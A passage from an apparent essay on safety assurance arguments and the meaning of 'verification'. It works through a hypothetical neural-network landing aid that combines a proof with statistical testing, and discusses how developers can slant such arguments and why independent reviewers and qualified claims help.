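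The engineers want to show that the aid is acceptably safe for advising pilots by day, at 20 listed runways, when visibility is at least 5 kilometres. They call an estimate misleading if it is wrong by more than 9 metres.

| Claim | Support | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| While the satellite position is within 3 metres of the truth, the aid never displays a misleading estimate | Proof about the comparison program | The running program matches its model, and both positions refer to the same moment |
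| On approaches where the satellite position is wrong by more than 3 metres, the aid displays a misleading estimate at most 1% of the time | 300 independent test approaches with such errors and no misleading estimate (95% confidence) | The tests resemble the approaches and errors that occur in use |
| Pilots can land or break off the approach safely if the display goes blank | The judgement of test pilots after sessions in a simulator | The simulator is realistic, and other pilots would cope as well |

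A displayed estimate is at most 6 metres from the satellite position, which is at most 3 metres from the true position, so the estimate is wrong by at most 9 metres. This proof holds whatever the network does, so it does not establish anything about the network's behaviour.

The second claim uses the 3/n bound and depends heavily on the network, because the program can detect a wrong satellite position only if the network's estimate is accurate enough to differ from it.

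Suppose the satellite position is wrong by more than 3 metres on at most one approach in 1,000, a figure that needs its own evidence. The aid can mislead the pilot only on those approaches, and on no more than 1% of them, so it misleads the pilot on at most one approach in 100,000. This combines proof and sampling, as He and colleagues propose, and needs far fewer tests than sampling alone.

Although the argument contains a proof, the argument as a whole is not a proof, because its final step depends on judgement. Somebody has to decide that one in 100,000 is rare enough, that 9 metres is a sensible limit, and that the engineers haven't missed another danger, such as a pilot who watches the display instead of the runway.

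The structure also helps when the system changes. If the developers retrain the network, the proof still holds, but they have to repeat the 300 tests. If the display now goes blank more often, they should also ask the test pilots again. Lee and colleagues note that many companies build products on another firm's language model, which may change without notice. Such a company can use the argument to see which claims it has to check again, but only if it finds out about the change.

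### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

The main objection to assurance arguments is that people can write them to support a conclusion they have already chosen. The writer is often the developer, who wants permission to sell the product. Suppose the engineers first tested the landing aid in visibility down to 3 kilometres, and it gave misleading estimates on four hazy approaches. They could raise the minimum visibility to 5 kilometres, drop the hazy tests and report that no failures remain.

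The engineers chose the new limit after seeing which tests failed, so even if the limit is sensible, the remaining tests no longer support the 1% bound and the engineers need to run new ones. A reader can't know this if the written argument leaves out the first round of tests.

Developers can also choose an easy standard of comparison. Lee and colleagues observe that developers of AI systems often argue that their system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have been formally certified.

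Defenders can reply that every kind of evidence involves choices like these. An engineer can prove that a system meets a weak specification, and a company can advertise the one benchmark its model did well on. In an assurance argument, the author has to write down the claims, the evidence and the reasoning, so a critic can attack each of them. NIST asks evaluators to explain their choices and to report what they could not measure. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) makes similar demands for the security of AI agents, including a register of what remains unknown and a named person responsible for each part.

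Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each argument, and that a registry keep the approved versions. If the engineers had submitted the earlier version, a reviewer could then see that the minimum visibility had changed from 3 to 5 kilometres and ask why.

This reply is convincing about mistakes in the written argument but weaker about omissions, because reviewers who read only the argument may not notice a danger it never mentions. A safety case for the early-warning station at Thule could have contained no mistakes and still have failed to consider radar echoes from the moon. Reviewers therefore need to be independent of the developer, with the time and authority to run their own tests and look for dangers the author missed. Armstrong recalls that "independent" verification and validation of software originally meant that a different company did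 it.

### Three ways to use the word

People can describe the landing aid accurately by reserving "verified" for proof, using it in the broader ISO sense, or qualifying it each time.

| Choice | What they could say about the landing aid |
|---|---|
| Reserve | The comparison program is verified. The aid as a whole is tested and approved. |
| Broaden | The aid is verified. |
| Qualify | We have verified by proof that the aid displays no estimate more than 9 metres out while the satellite position is within 3 metres. We have verified by 300 tests, at 95% confidence, that it misleads pilots on at most 1% of approaches with larger satellite errors. |

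If "verification" is reserved for proof, people can still take the word to cover untested cases. But this usage conflicts with the documents of ISO, IEEE and the aviation regulators, which engineers have to follow. It can also mislead people about what makes the landing aid safe. Only the simplest part of the aid would count as verified, although pilots depend just as much on the tests and on the test pilots' judgement. A buyer might also hear that the program is verified and assume that the whole aid is.

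Broadening the word "verification" lets people use it for AI as they do for other products. NIST wants its terms to be as consistent as possible with those in other fields, partly because reports on AI systems increasingly form part of wider audits and safety reviews. The disadvantage is that a buyer can then no longer tell from the word "verified" whether the evidence is a proof, 300 tests or a review of documents. This kind of ambiguity mattered a great deal when sellers marketed the VIPER microprocessor as verified.

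The ISO sense still requires objective evidence and a stated requirement. A language model that rereads and approves its own answer does not provide objective evidence, although some researchers would call it a verifier. A developer could verify that a general-purpose chatbot refuses a certain kind of request in 99% of tests, but calling the chatbot "verified" would mean nothing without a list of the requirements it had met.

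Qualifying the word "verification" means stating which property was verified, under what assumptions and by what method. Engineers from both traditions can accept such a statement, and readers can see what the evidence does and does not cover. It also makes weak claims easier to spot, because a company has to say what it verified, even if that is very little.

The qualified description of the landing aid takes two long sentences, still omits some of the assumptions and requires the reader to understand what 95% confidence means. People who repeat it will probably shorten it, and an advertisement may keep only the word "verified". NIST compromises in its outline by writing "formal verification" when it means proof. The extra word identifies the method but not the property or the assumptions, so the developer still has to publish those where a buyer can find them.
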